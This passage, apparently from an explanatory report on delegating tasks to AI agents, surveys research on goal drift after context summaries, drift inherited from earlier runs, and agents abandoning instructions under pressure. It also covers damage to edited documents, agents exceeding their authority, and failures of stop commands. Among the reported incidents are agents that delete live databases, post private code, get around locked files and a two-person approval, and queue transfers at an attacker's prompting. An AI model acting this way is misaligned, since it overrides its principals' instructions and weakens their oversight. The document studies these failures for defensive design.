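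Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, so it may leave out constraints that it needs only to continue correctly. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the files may not include those constraints. Ana's agent could reconstruct her travel plans from the calendar and booking confirmations, but it would not learn from either that it has to ask before accepting an invitation.

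The losses add up when an agent summarises repeatedly, because each new summary starts from the previous one. In one of Salle and colleagues' tests, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summary prompt asked for lasting constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for the older GPT-5.3-Codex.

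The agents' scores barely reflected this. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can read about a million tokens at once, performance hardly changed whether the software summarised after 160,000 tokens or 380,000. Similarly, an agent that had lost half of Ana's rules could still plan her trips well.

A lost rule leads to a violation only if the agent has a reason to break it. In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so losing rules to compaction could not have started it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the link more directly by giving seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke a rule with the full history in view. After one compaction, the models did so in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

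Chen also checked that the missing rule, not the length of the history, caused the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rules with a long, uncompressed history. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary without it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 also broke the rules in 53% of cases when it worked from a summary that DeepSeek's model had written, so its good record came largely from writing better summaries.

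Violations rose most, from 0% to 50%, for rules a company had chosen for itself, such as a spending limit. They rose by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not revealing secret keys, because models often refuse such requests without any instruction. Training therefore offers little protection for a rule that only Ana has. However, Chen's summaries were very short, and violations fell from 28% to 7% when he allowed 300 words instead of 15.

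### When the instruction is still in view

The best-known experiment on goal drift involves no summaries. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models run a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which is the standing text at the start of everything the model reads, gave the agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each step, representing three months of trading, the agent received prices and news and bought or sold shares. They measured drift as

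drift = b − e,

where b is the share of the budget that the agent put into suitable companies when nothing distracted it, and e is the share it put into them in the test. If an agent invested 80% suitably in the undisturbed run and 60% in the test, its score was 0.2. A score of 1 would be complete drift.

One test examined whether recent material could make an agent drift from its goal. For 30 steps, the agent received articles and emails arguing for the opposite goal, though none told it to switch. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. When the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal, drift almost disappeared.

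In another test, the system prompt gave the agent a subgoal of pursuing profit until the fund reached a certain size, after which it was to return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to the original goal even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell shares it no longer needed. It still adhered nearly perfectly to its goal beyond 100,000 tokens.

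The other models also drifted more by failing to undo earlier work than by taking new wrong actions. Ana's agent might likewise start asking about invitations again but leave in her calendar the ones it had wrongly accepted.

A subgoal can gradually lead an agent away from its instructions. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift is hard to detect as it happens because each action looks plausible. Checking the final result may reveal the departure only after the agent has done much of the work.

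Arike and colleagues asked why a long period of pursuing profit made agents worse at returning to their goal. They first replaced that period with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. They then kept the users' messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text. Agents drifted more when the history contained more of this text, which is consistent with copying the pattern of their earlier replies. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and they call this evidence only suggestive.

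### Inheriting another agent's drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues) repeated the trading experiment in March 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted during 30 steps of pressure, although GPT-4o mini still did. The system prompt stated the goal even more explicitly than in the original study.

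The newer models did less well when Menon and colleagues had them continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. The system prompt still stated the right goal, and ten steps remained. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason in writing before acting usually recognised the goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

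In a version with a 32-step subgoal, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently recovered. The others tended to invest new money correctly but keep the unsuitable shares they had inherited.

Ana's agent could end up in this position after an ordinary software update. If the company replaces the underlying model in July, the new model will read the old one's notes and sent mail, which contain weeks of invitations accepted without asking her. It might keep accepting invitations without asking, even though it would never have started doing so itself and Ana's instruction is still there.

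An agent's own history can also make it slow to adopt a new instruction. Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. If Ana edits a standing instruction, it may therefore help to tell the agent about the change.

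It is unclear how often inherited drift occurs in practice. The trading test relied on one run by GPT-4o mini, and results varied considerably between repetitions. Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, in which the agent had to put insured patients first while messages urged it to go by medical need. Of the models that took over a drifted run in this simulation, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. The others may have recovered because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

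### When an instruction conflicts with trained values

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents abandon some instructions more readily than others. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each worked through 12 programming requests in a row, under an instruction that favoured one value over another. For example, one instruction required the agent to export user records with names intact, under an authorised agreement, because other teams needed complete data, while another required it to anonymise the records. In half of the experiments, the code contained comments arguing against the instruction. The researchers ran each combination ten times.

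GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 abandoned the instruction to export full records far more readily than the instruction to anonymise them. GPT-5 mini followed the export instruction when there were no hostile comments, but broke it almost every time when there were. In another experiment, the models were told to save time by skipping a security check. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose from 0% at the start to 100% by the ninth request, while the other two models rarely broke the instruction. Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes drifted in the opposite direction, from anonymising records to exporting personal data, after comments praised the data's usefulness.

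Some of this behaviour resembles good judgement. The comments included supposed notices from security reviewers and lawyers, one of which warned of large fines. A human programmer who read such a notice might also stop exporting names. But anyone with access to the files could have written it, and the person who gave the instruction had not withdrawn it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the problem of distinguishing acceptable adaptation from goal drift as unsolved.

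Ana's rule about invitations doesn't conflict with any strong value, so an agent is less likely to drift from it in this way. The experiments covered only privacy and security, in small projects with somewhat artificial instructions. But they suggest that a short trial could mislead her, because GPT-5 mini followed the instruction about the security check at first and abandoned it later.

### Damage to the work itself

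People who delegate an edit also expect the agent to leave the rest of the document intact, usually without saying so. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests whether agents do this, using DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft Research benchmark that covers 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation.

Each test starts with a real document and a reversible edit. For example, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one in a new session. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. Software written for each field compares the two documents by content, so changing 200 grams of butter to 800 counts heavily, but writing it as 0.2 kilograms does not count. Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions.

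The table shows the results for five of the 19 models. A critical failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Content intact after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
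| GPT-5.1 | 90.8% | 69.9% | 60.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The best three models lost about 25% of the content on average. If each interaction destroyed the same fraction r of what remained, then

(1 − r)²⁰ = 0.75, so r ≈ 1.4%.

At that rate, a round trip would lose less than 3% of the document and no run would have a critical failure. In the actual runs, models reproduced the document almost perfectly in some rounds but lost 10 to 30 points or more in a few others. Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of the damage to these critical failures.

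Gemini 3.1 Pro's losses were uneven. It lost 19 points on average, and critical failures caused 86% of that loss. Only 38% of its runs had a critical failure, so those runs must have lost an average of roughly 43 points to such failures, while smaller errors accounted for an average of fewer than 3 points per run. Someone who delegated to it would usually get back a nearly intact document and sometimes a badly damaged one. An average loss of 1.4% per interaction describes neither outcome, and it would give users the false impression that they can tell how the whole job is going from a quick look at any one edit.

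Early results can mislead for the same reason. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after two interactions, but ended at 48.3% and 64.1%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Vending-Bench, where agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it collapsed into a loop and rarely recovered. These collapses were not clearly linked to the context window filling up.

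DELEGATE-52 provides little evidence about forgotten instructions, because every interaction is a separate session with its instruction in full view. The damage it measures comes from models carrying out instructions badly. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* adds that the benchmark is a stress test with little human checking, and that products can reduce the damage by verifying each step. In Python code, the strong models lost less than 1% on average. However, all four models tested with basic file-editing tools did worse than without them. GPT-5.4's final score, for example, fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

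### How far better models have reduced the problem

Newer models have improved. Arike and colleagues found drift in every model they tested in 2025, and less than a year later most newer models kept to their goal under the same kind of pressure. OpenAI's best score on DELEGATE-52 rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4, which was released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o. All seven of Chen's models obeyed every rule that was still in their context. These results are the strongest evidence that a principal can assume alignment within a task. If Ana gives a clear instruction that stays in the context, and nothing in the history conflicts with it, a current model will probably follow it to the end of an ordinary job.

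The improvement is less certain when those conditions fail. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* cites research in which agents broke constraints when under pressure to deliver results, and newer generations were not reliably safer. Tang and colleagues found that agents in everyday coding sessions also break rules they have read, although the data do not show how often agents follow them.

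A model can't follow an instruction that no longer appears in anything it reads. Better models can reduce this problem by writing better summaries, as the difference between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex suggests, and by reading more before they need one. In Salle and colleagues' tests, the GPT models summarised 15 to 28 times per run when the limit was 160,000 tokens, and at most about twice when it was 380,000. But people also give more capable agents longer jobs, and six months of Ana's mail and travel would probably require many summaries even with a very large context window.

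The software can prevent that loss without new feedback from Ana if it stores her instruction separately from the summary and adds it back each time. When Wang and colleagues had a separate program extract the constraints and attach them to the compressed text, more than 90% were kept. Inherited habits and sudden damage to a document are harder to prevent this way, because both can occur while the instruction is still in the agent's context.

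## When an agent should act, ask or stop

Ana's agent can avoid some mistakes by asking her before it acts. But every question takes some of her time, and if it asked about everything, it would save her none. The agent needs a way to tell which questions are worth asking, and Ana must be able to stop it when it judges wrongly.

### What a question is worth

An agent should ask a question if the expected loss that the answer would avoid is greater than the cost of asking. Suppose Ana is going to a conference in Boston and her agent has found a non-refundable hotel room for $300. The agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the room is wrong for her, in which case she loses the $300. If she would always spot the mistake when asked, the question avoids an expected loss of

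0.10 × $300 = $30.

Answering takes about $2 worth of her time, so the agent should ask. More generally, if p is the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of the question, the agent should ask when

pL > c.

With these figures, asking is worthwhile unless the agent is more than about 99.3% sure of the booking. The same logic applies to the off-switch game, except that consulting the person carries no penalty.

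Small changes in the circumstances can change the answer, as these invented variations show.

| Circumstances | Expected loss avoided by asking | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $30 | $2 | Ask |
| Ana can cancel free of charge, which would take $10 worth of her time | $1 | $2 | Book, and tell her |
| Ana is on a plane, and the price will rise by $40 before she can reply | $30 | $42 | Book |
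| Ana is in a hurry and would spot only half of the mistakes | $15 | $2 | Ask |
| Her calendar already settles the matter | $0 | $2 | Check the calendar and book |
| The same doubt affects five bookings | Up to $150 | $2 | Ask once and store the answer |

The last figure is a maximum because Ana might notice the first bad booking and correct the agent before it made the others.

The calculation is only as accurate as the agent's estimate of p. If the true chance of a mistake is 10% but the agent estimates 0.5%, it expects a question to save only $1.50 and books without asking. An overconfident agent therefore skips questions it should ask. Kolt suggests training agents to be uncertain about their principal's goals, which would make them more likely to ask for clarification.

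The agent should also group questions that can wait. Ten separate messages interrupt Ana ten times, and approval fatigue can make her later answers less reliable.

### Decisions the agent should leave to Ana

Sometimes an agent should ask even when a mistake would do almost no harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman named Emily who asks her agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. By the time the agent returns a list, it has already archived several threads and deleted a few emails. The threads were unimportant and the emails were promotions, so she has lost nothing. An agent that considered only expected loss would have had little reason to ask her first, but Emily had requested suggestions and kept the decision for herself.

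Ana did the same when she told her agent to ask before accepting any invitation. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that she would accept a dinner, and a wrong acceptance would cost her $50 worth of time and embarrassment. The expected loss is 50 cents, which is less than the $2 cost of asking, so the agent would accept. But Ana may have reasons that the agent cannot put a dollar value on, such as wanting to know who else is coming before her client hears that she is. She may also have to answer for what the agent does, as Zhang and colleagues point out about professional work.

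Using the calculation only for actions within the agent's scope of authority is simpler than adding a penalty for acting without authority. Outside that scope, the agent should ask or leave the matter alone, however small the expected loss. A penalty of $200 would make the agent ask about the dinner, but someone has to choose the figure, and a large enough expected gain would still outweigh it. If Ana would want her agent to break a minor rule to save her $10,000, she can authorise exceptions for emergencies.

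The calculation also omits losses to other people. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing what a booking system allowed it to do. When told to undo this, it could not restore the stranger's place. The agent's user may have lost nothing, but her agent had no right to give that place away because she had no such right herself.

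### Authority and loyalty in law

An instruction seldom lists everything an agent may do, so the agent has to work out the limits of its authority. Courts do the same for people who act for others, using a body of rules called agency law. Agency law starts from the idea that an agent can use his power for more purposes than he is allowed to, an observation Kolt takes from the legal scholar Tamar Frankel.

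*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains actual and implied authority with the example of someone who sends a document by overnight mail for you. His actual authority covers what you told him to do. It also includes implied authority to do whatever he reasonably understands the task to require. If you did not name a courier, he may choose one. If you allowed him $100 and wanted delivery by ten, he could probably pay $95 for a courier he trusted more than the $75 postal service. If he spent $150, he would exceed his authority and owe you $50.

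By this standard, Ana's agent may choose the airline, but it may not buy a €450 ticket, because she set a limit of €400. Long and Chilton's example, in which the agent used the traveller's personal card, is harder to judge. The agent could defend this on the grounds that it had to pay somehow, but a human assistant who found the company account expired would probably have asked before using his employer's personal card, unless the fare was about to disappear.

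Kolt explains that under agency law, an agent must interpret the principal's words, her conduct and the situation, and must sometimes seek clarification. The agent must also make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that she would want to know. An agent that paid with the wrong card and reported only that the flight was booked would fail in that duty, even if it had authority to pay. Kolt concludes that authority emerges from continuing interpretation and interaction, which fits the view that alignment has to be maintained. He also acknowledges that asking for clarification takes up the principal's time and can defeat the purpose of delegating.

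Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a seller who reasonably relies on an agent's job title, email signature or purchase order can hold the principal to a contract even if the agent had no actual authority to make it. Riedl and Desai explain that the principal is responsible for managing these appearances. Ana's agent writes in her name from her email address, so if courts treat it like a human assistant, she could owe money under an agreement she never approved.

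The duty of loyalty requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Suppose you give someone $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and he finds them for $9,000. He may not keep the difference, even though you received what you asked for at the price you expected. Because of this duty, the principal doesn't have to list every way an agent might exploit the arrangement.

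#### Where the comparison with a human agent fails

Unlike a human agent, software never agrees to work under the principal's control, and neither legal penalties nor the loss of future business deters it. Ana's agent cannot repay the extra €50 on a ticket, so she bears the loss unless the developer, the airline or her bank covers it. Riedl and Desai expect existing payment systems to limit the damage from many such errors, because banks can reverse payments and refuse those above a customer's limit. These safeguards protect Ana's purchases better than her correspondence, because a bank cannot withdraw an acceptance that her agent has sent to a client.

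The duty to inform is also difficult to apply because it covers what an agent knows or should know, and Kolt points out that researchers still cannot reliably establish what a model knows.

Loyalty is also harder to ensure when the company behind the agent has its own interests, as with the hotel commission. Riedl and Desai point out that a human agent who chose a more expensive item because of such a deal would have breached his duty, even if the price was within the principal's limit. They note that OpenAI's published specification of February 2025 ranked the platform's instructions above the developer's, and both above the user's. This ranking can serve legitimate purposes, but it would also let a company give hidden instructions that override the user's interest.

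The law is therefore more useful to designers as a standard than as a deterrent. An agent can try to act as its principal would reasonably expect even though no court can punish it for failing. Researchers have to measure whether current models do so.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to measure this. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, turned each into a task, and created 242 variations, for a total of 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and office work. Each task has what they call an authorization contract, made up of three parts:

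- The instruction that the agent receives.
- The criteria for completing the task.
- One or more specific actions that go beyond what the principal authorised.

In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. In one run, the agent found the right fix but exceeded its authority by posting sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

The test environment did not block agents from overstepping, so that researchers could see what they would do. Agents could still finish every task without overstepping. They could also consult a simulated user, who answered only when contacted, refused any proposal that went too far, and never volunteered where the limits were.

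Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) each attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its working loop. This made 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results. A human annotator checked 100 runs and agreed with the judge's verdict on authority in 97 of them.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. The rate was almost the same among runs where the agent completed the task, 19.1% of which included an unauthorised action.

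| Comparison | Share of runs beyond authority | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% | Same tasks, models and harnesses |
| Action would / would not cause direct harm | 17.9% / 20.8% | 91 matched pairs of tasks |
| Malicious text / ordinary pressure | 17.6% / 23.5% | 87 matched pairs of tasks |
| Agent consulted / did not consult the user before finishing | 14.0% / 21.6% | The agents chose whether to ask |

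Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall. Across combinations of model and harness, its effect on the rate ranged from a decrease of 5.9 percentage points to an increase of 5.6, but none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More reasoning would help an agent that is trying to work out a boundary more than one that has not noticed there is a boundary to consider.

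The difference between harmful and harmless actions was not statistically significant either. Unauthorised actions without direct harm made up 36.6% of the total, and a test that counted only safety or privacy harms would have missed them. The difference between malicious text and ordinary pressure, however, was significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that current safety training may teach models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to respect limits on their authority, which would fit both results.

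The researchers' claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one is too strong for everyday use. Every original task came from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and the researchers built a source of pressure into each one. Most of Ana's bookings involve no such pressure. But the benchmark counts only the unauthorised actions that its designers listed in advance, so it may have missed others.

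### Does asking keep an agent within its authority?

In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overstepped less often than those that didn't, for every model setting and every harness. After adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, Zhang and colleagues found that consulting was associated with 40% lower odds of overstepping.

This is only an association, because the agents chose when to ask. Some tasks may make the limit obvious, for example because a file is labeled "private". In those tasks, an agent might be more likely both to ask and to stay within its authority, even if the answer taught it nothing. The adjustment for subject area would not remove this effect, since tasks about travel, for example, can differ greatly in how visible their limits are. The researchers also counted every question to the user, whether or not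 it was about authority.

If agents tend to ask when a task is unusually ambiguous, the figures could instead understate how many violations their questions prevent. A better test would run the same tasks with and without the option of asking, or require agents to ask on randomly chosen tasks.

It is still plausible that asking prevents some violations, because the simulated user refused any unauthorised action that the agent proposed. But if every agent had consulted the user and the violation rate had fallen to 14.0% throughout, only about a quarter of the violations would have disappeared. An agent can ask about one part of a task and still commit a violation in another, for example by asking Ana which hotel she prefers and then paying with the wrong card.

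The benchmark does not measure whether the questions were worth interrupting the user for. Its simulated user always answered, however often the agent asked. The agents asked before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. A real principal might have found some of those questions annoying, and agents may ask more or less often in ordinary use.

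### Stating the limits in advance

A principal can spare an agent some questions by stating the limits at the start. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs that tempted them to do too much. When the researchers removed a statement of scope, one agent's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0% to 17.1%. In one job, the user asks for a tidy-up of a folder that contains two junk files and an old backup, which holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest, but some agents deleted everything.

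The 17.1% figure describes Claude Code running GLM-4.6, a model from another company, on 76 scenarios. Each scenario had two versions, identical except that one included a block of text stating what the user had consented to. Without the block, the agent overstepped in 13 of the 76. Removing the block had a similar effect with other models, raising the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

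Qu and colleagues picked these scenarios by hand and describe the result as an upper bound for situations especially sensitive to wording. In a larger set, where they also varied details such as the style of the request and the clutter in the folder, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Results on the small set also varied widely between runs. Without the consent text, MiniMax-M2.7's rate was 6.6% in one run and 21.1% in another.

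The finding therefore suggests that stating the scope can prevent some unrequested actions, and that it prevents many more in some situations than in others. Qu and colleagues also conclude that a benchmark that states the limits in every prompt will make agents look more careful than they are with users who leave them out.

A study with a different method supports the value of an explicit rule. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions from *SWE-chat*, cut each one partway through, and had a language model continue it in the user's place. They tested three models in three situations, which gave 900 continuations. In one situation, a file that the agent needed to change was locked. When the project's instruction file explicitly prohibited getting around such protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro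 stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 still did it.

Most of the continuations showed little or no overreach. The three models' average overreach scores were between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten continuations received the lowest score. But the models differed when the user only asked questions, such as why a program was slow. Kimi K3 was about twice as likely as the next model to treat such a question as an instruction to change something. Ana would have the same problem if she asked why the 7:40 flight was so expensive and the agent moved her to a cheaper one.

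#### Building the question into the software

Designers can also have the software require an agent to ask, instead of relying on the model to ask. Qu and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, a program that asks the user before continuing, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in three more permissive programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the other programs, although its figures leave out runs that exceeded the time limit.

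The programs differ in other ways besides how often they ask, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of asking. Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands, as one of three harnesses, and found no comparable advantage, with rates between 18.1% and 19.7% across the three. The results may depend heavily on how researchers configure the same program and on whether its prompts catch the kinds of actions they test.

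### Complaints about asking too little and too much

Users who post about their agents complain more often about agents failing to ask than about agents asking too much. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) examined 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts describing an agent that departed from what its user expected, and 6,623 separate complaints within them.

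| Complaint | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Broke an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Acted outside the scope of the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Stopped before finishing | 301 | 4.5% |
| Took a serious or irreversible step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

Complaints about too little escalation outnumbered complaints about too much by more than three to one, but this doesn't show that agents ask too seldom. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than an unnecessary question because it makes a better story. The communities also consisted largely of programmers, some of whom may have turned off their agent's permission requests. When the researchers checked the classifier, about 95% of the failures it reported were real, but it missed about a third of the failures that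 human readers found.

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, showing each one written examples of five kinds of failure. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was essentially uncorrelated with how many of these users had experienced it (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The researchers therefore use Reddit to discover what can go wrong, not to measure how often it does.

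Even reliable counts of wrong actions and unnecessary questions would not show the right balance between them, because a wrong action can do much more harm. In the Boston hotel example, one wrong booking does as much harm as 150 unnecessary questions. An agent that followed the rule perfectly would still sometimes make a bad booking without asking, and it would ask many questions that turned out to be unnecessary. In the original example, Ana would tell the agent to go ahead nine times out of ten, and she might reasonably find the questions irritating even if she was better off for being asked.

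### What a stop command has to do

An agent sometimes needs to stop on its own. In one AuthorizationBench task, a user asked for this quarter's target figure. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside its workspace, opened a private finance file, and was still searching when it reached its step limit. At high effort, 22% of that model's runs reached the limit. An agent that has stopped making progress should tell its principal, since continuing spends her money and can take it further from what she authorised.

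If the agent doesn't stop, the principal has to stop it. Wang and colleagues studied how such attempts fail by classifying 695 incidents from two public collections of reports about AI systems. They identified 12 kinds of failure, four of which concern a person's ability to limit, stop or reverse what an agent does.

| Failure | Incidents | Incidents in which the agent acted largely on its own | Example |
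|---|---|---|---|
| The user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 | Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing |
| The user sees the problem too late to prevent the damage | 60 | 54 | A coding agent in Cursor deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 17 | A telephone company's software agent kept sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it |
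| Nobody can properly repair the damage | 42 | 20 | Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear one project's temporary files, erased a whole section of the drive |

One incident can involve several of these failures. The collections include only reported incidents, so the numbers do not measure how common each failure is in use. Many of the incidents involve chatbots or simpler devices rather than agents. But the cases are real, and together they indicate what a stop command has to do.

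A stop command has to reach the agent from wherever the principal is. In February 2026, a woman could not stop her agent from her phone while it was deleting her inbox. A German man's voice assistant began playing loud music at two in the morning while he was away. He could not turn it off from his phone either, and the music stopped only when the police entered his flat and unplugged the device.

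The stop command should also work even if the model doesn't act on it. If "stop" is only another message in the conversation, the model may not process it until it has finished several more actions, and may then weigh it against its other instructions. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of limits that users type into a prompt. Ordinary software can instead cut off the agent's tool access as soon as the principal presses a button. Carey recommends a similar mechanism, a separate shutdown module.

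A stop command should also halt work the agent has passed to other programs, which can continue after the model is cut off. The agent may have started assistants of its own or scheduled actions for later. In one incident, an attacker tricked a trading agent into queuing transfers, and nobody noticed them until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency was gone. If Ana presses stop on Sunday, the command should also hold the six emails her agent scheduled for Monday morning.

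A sudden stop can also do damage. Suppose the agent is moving Ana to a later flight and has cancelled the old ticket but not yet bought the new one. If it stops there, she has no seat. The software should group steps that belong together, and either finish or reverse the whole group before it stops. The agent should then report what it has done, what is left undone and what it cannot reverse, and it should not resume until Ana tells it to.

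The database that disappeared in nine seconds was gone too quickly for a stop command to save it. For such actions, the system has to obtain approval first, and the agent must not be able to bypass that check. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was given a bug to fix and inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it avoid the two-person approval normally required for changes to a live system. It deleted and rebuilt part of the system, taking a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

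After a stop, the principal's ability to repair the damage depends on what the agent has left intact. The Antigravity agent's command bypassed the recycle bin, so attempts to recover the files largely failed. Ana's agent could move emails to a trash folder instead of deleting them, choose refundable fares when they cost little more, and hold outgoing mail for a few minutes. These precautions reduce the loss from a mistake, so the agent needs to ask fewer questions.

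## How people's supervision changes with experience

An approval request or a stop button protects Ana only if she notices that something is wrong. By June she just skims a weekly list of her agent's actions. Whether this matters depends on how reliable the agent is and whether she would still recognise its mistakes if she looked.

Researchers call trust calibrated when a person relies on a system about as much as its reliability warrants. Over-reliance means accepting work that she should have checked or rejected. A person can check less without over-relying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one booking in 200 is wrong and that Ana takes two minutes to check each booking. She would spend almost seven hours checking to find each mistake. If she can usually fix a mistake with an hour on the phone to an airline, she is right to stop checking routine bookings. She would be over-relying if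 she also stopped reading replies to her clients, where a mistake could lose her a contract.

People have trouble calibrating their trust in an agent because checking its work is also how they learn how reliable it is. If they stop checking in June and the company replaces the underlying model in July, their trust is based on a model they no longer use.

### Why a reliable system is hard to supervise

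*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automated whatever they could and left human operators to watch the system and take over when it failed. That gave operators the hardest part of the job and removed the routine work that had prepared them for it.

Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators keep a log, but this didn't solve the problem because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

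Taking over is even harder, because skills and knowledge fade without use, and an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without it. Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills. The most successful automated systems may require the most operator training, because people rarely need to step in.

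Ana arranged her own travel for years, so she knows roughly what a flight to Lyon costs and which connections are too tight. After a summer of letting the agent book her travel, she knows less. If the agent asks her what to do about a cancelled flight, she may not remember which hotel and dinner reservations depend on it.

Unlike a plant operator, a person supervising an AI agent can usually take an hour to think, and much of what she checks is whether she likes the result. When the agent books her travel, she may forget what a normal fare is but will still know that she hates early mornings. Lack of practice should therefore weaken her ability to catch factual errors more than her ability to state a preference.

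### From approving to monitoring

In a February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

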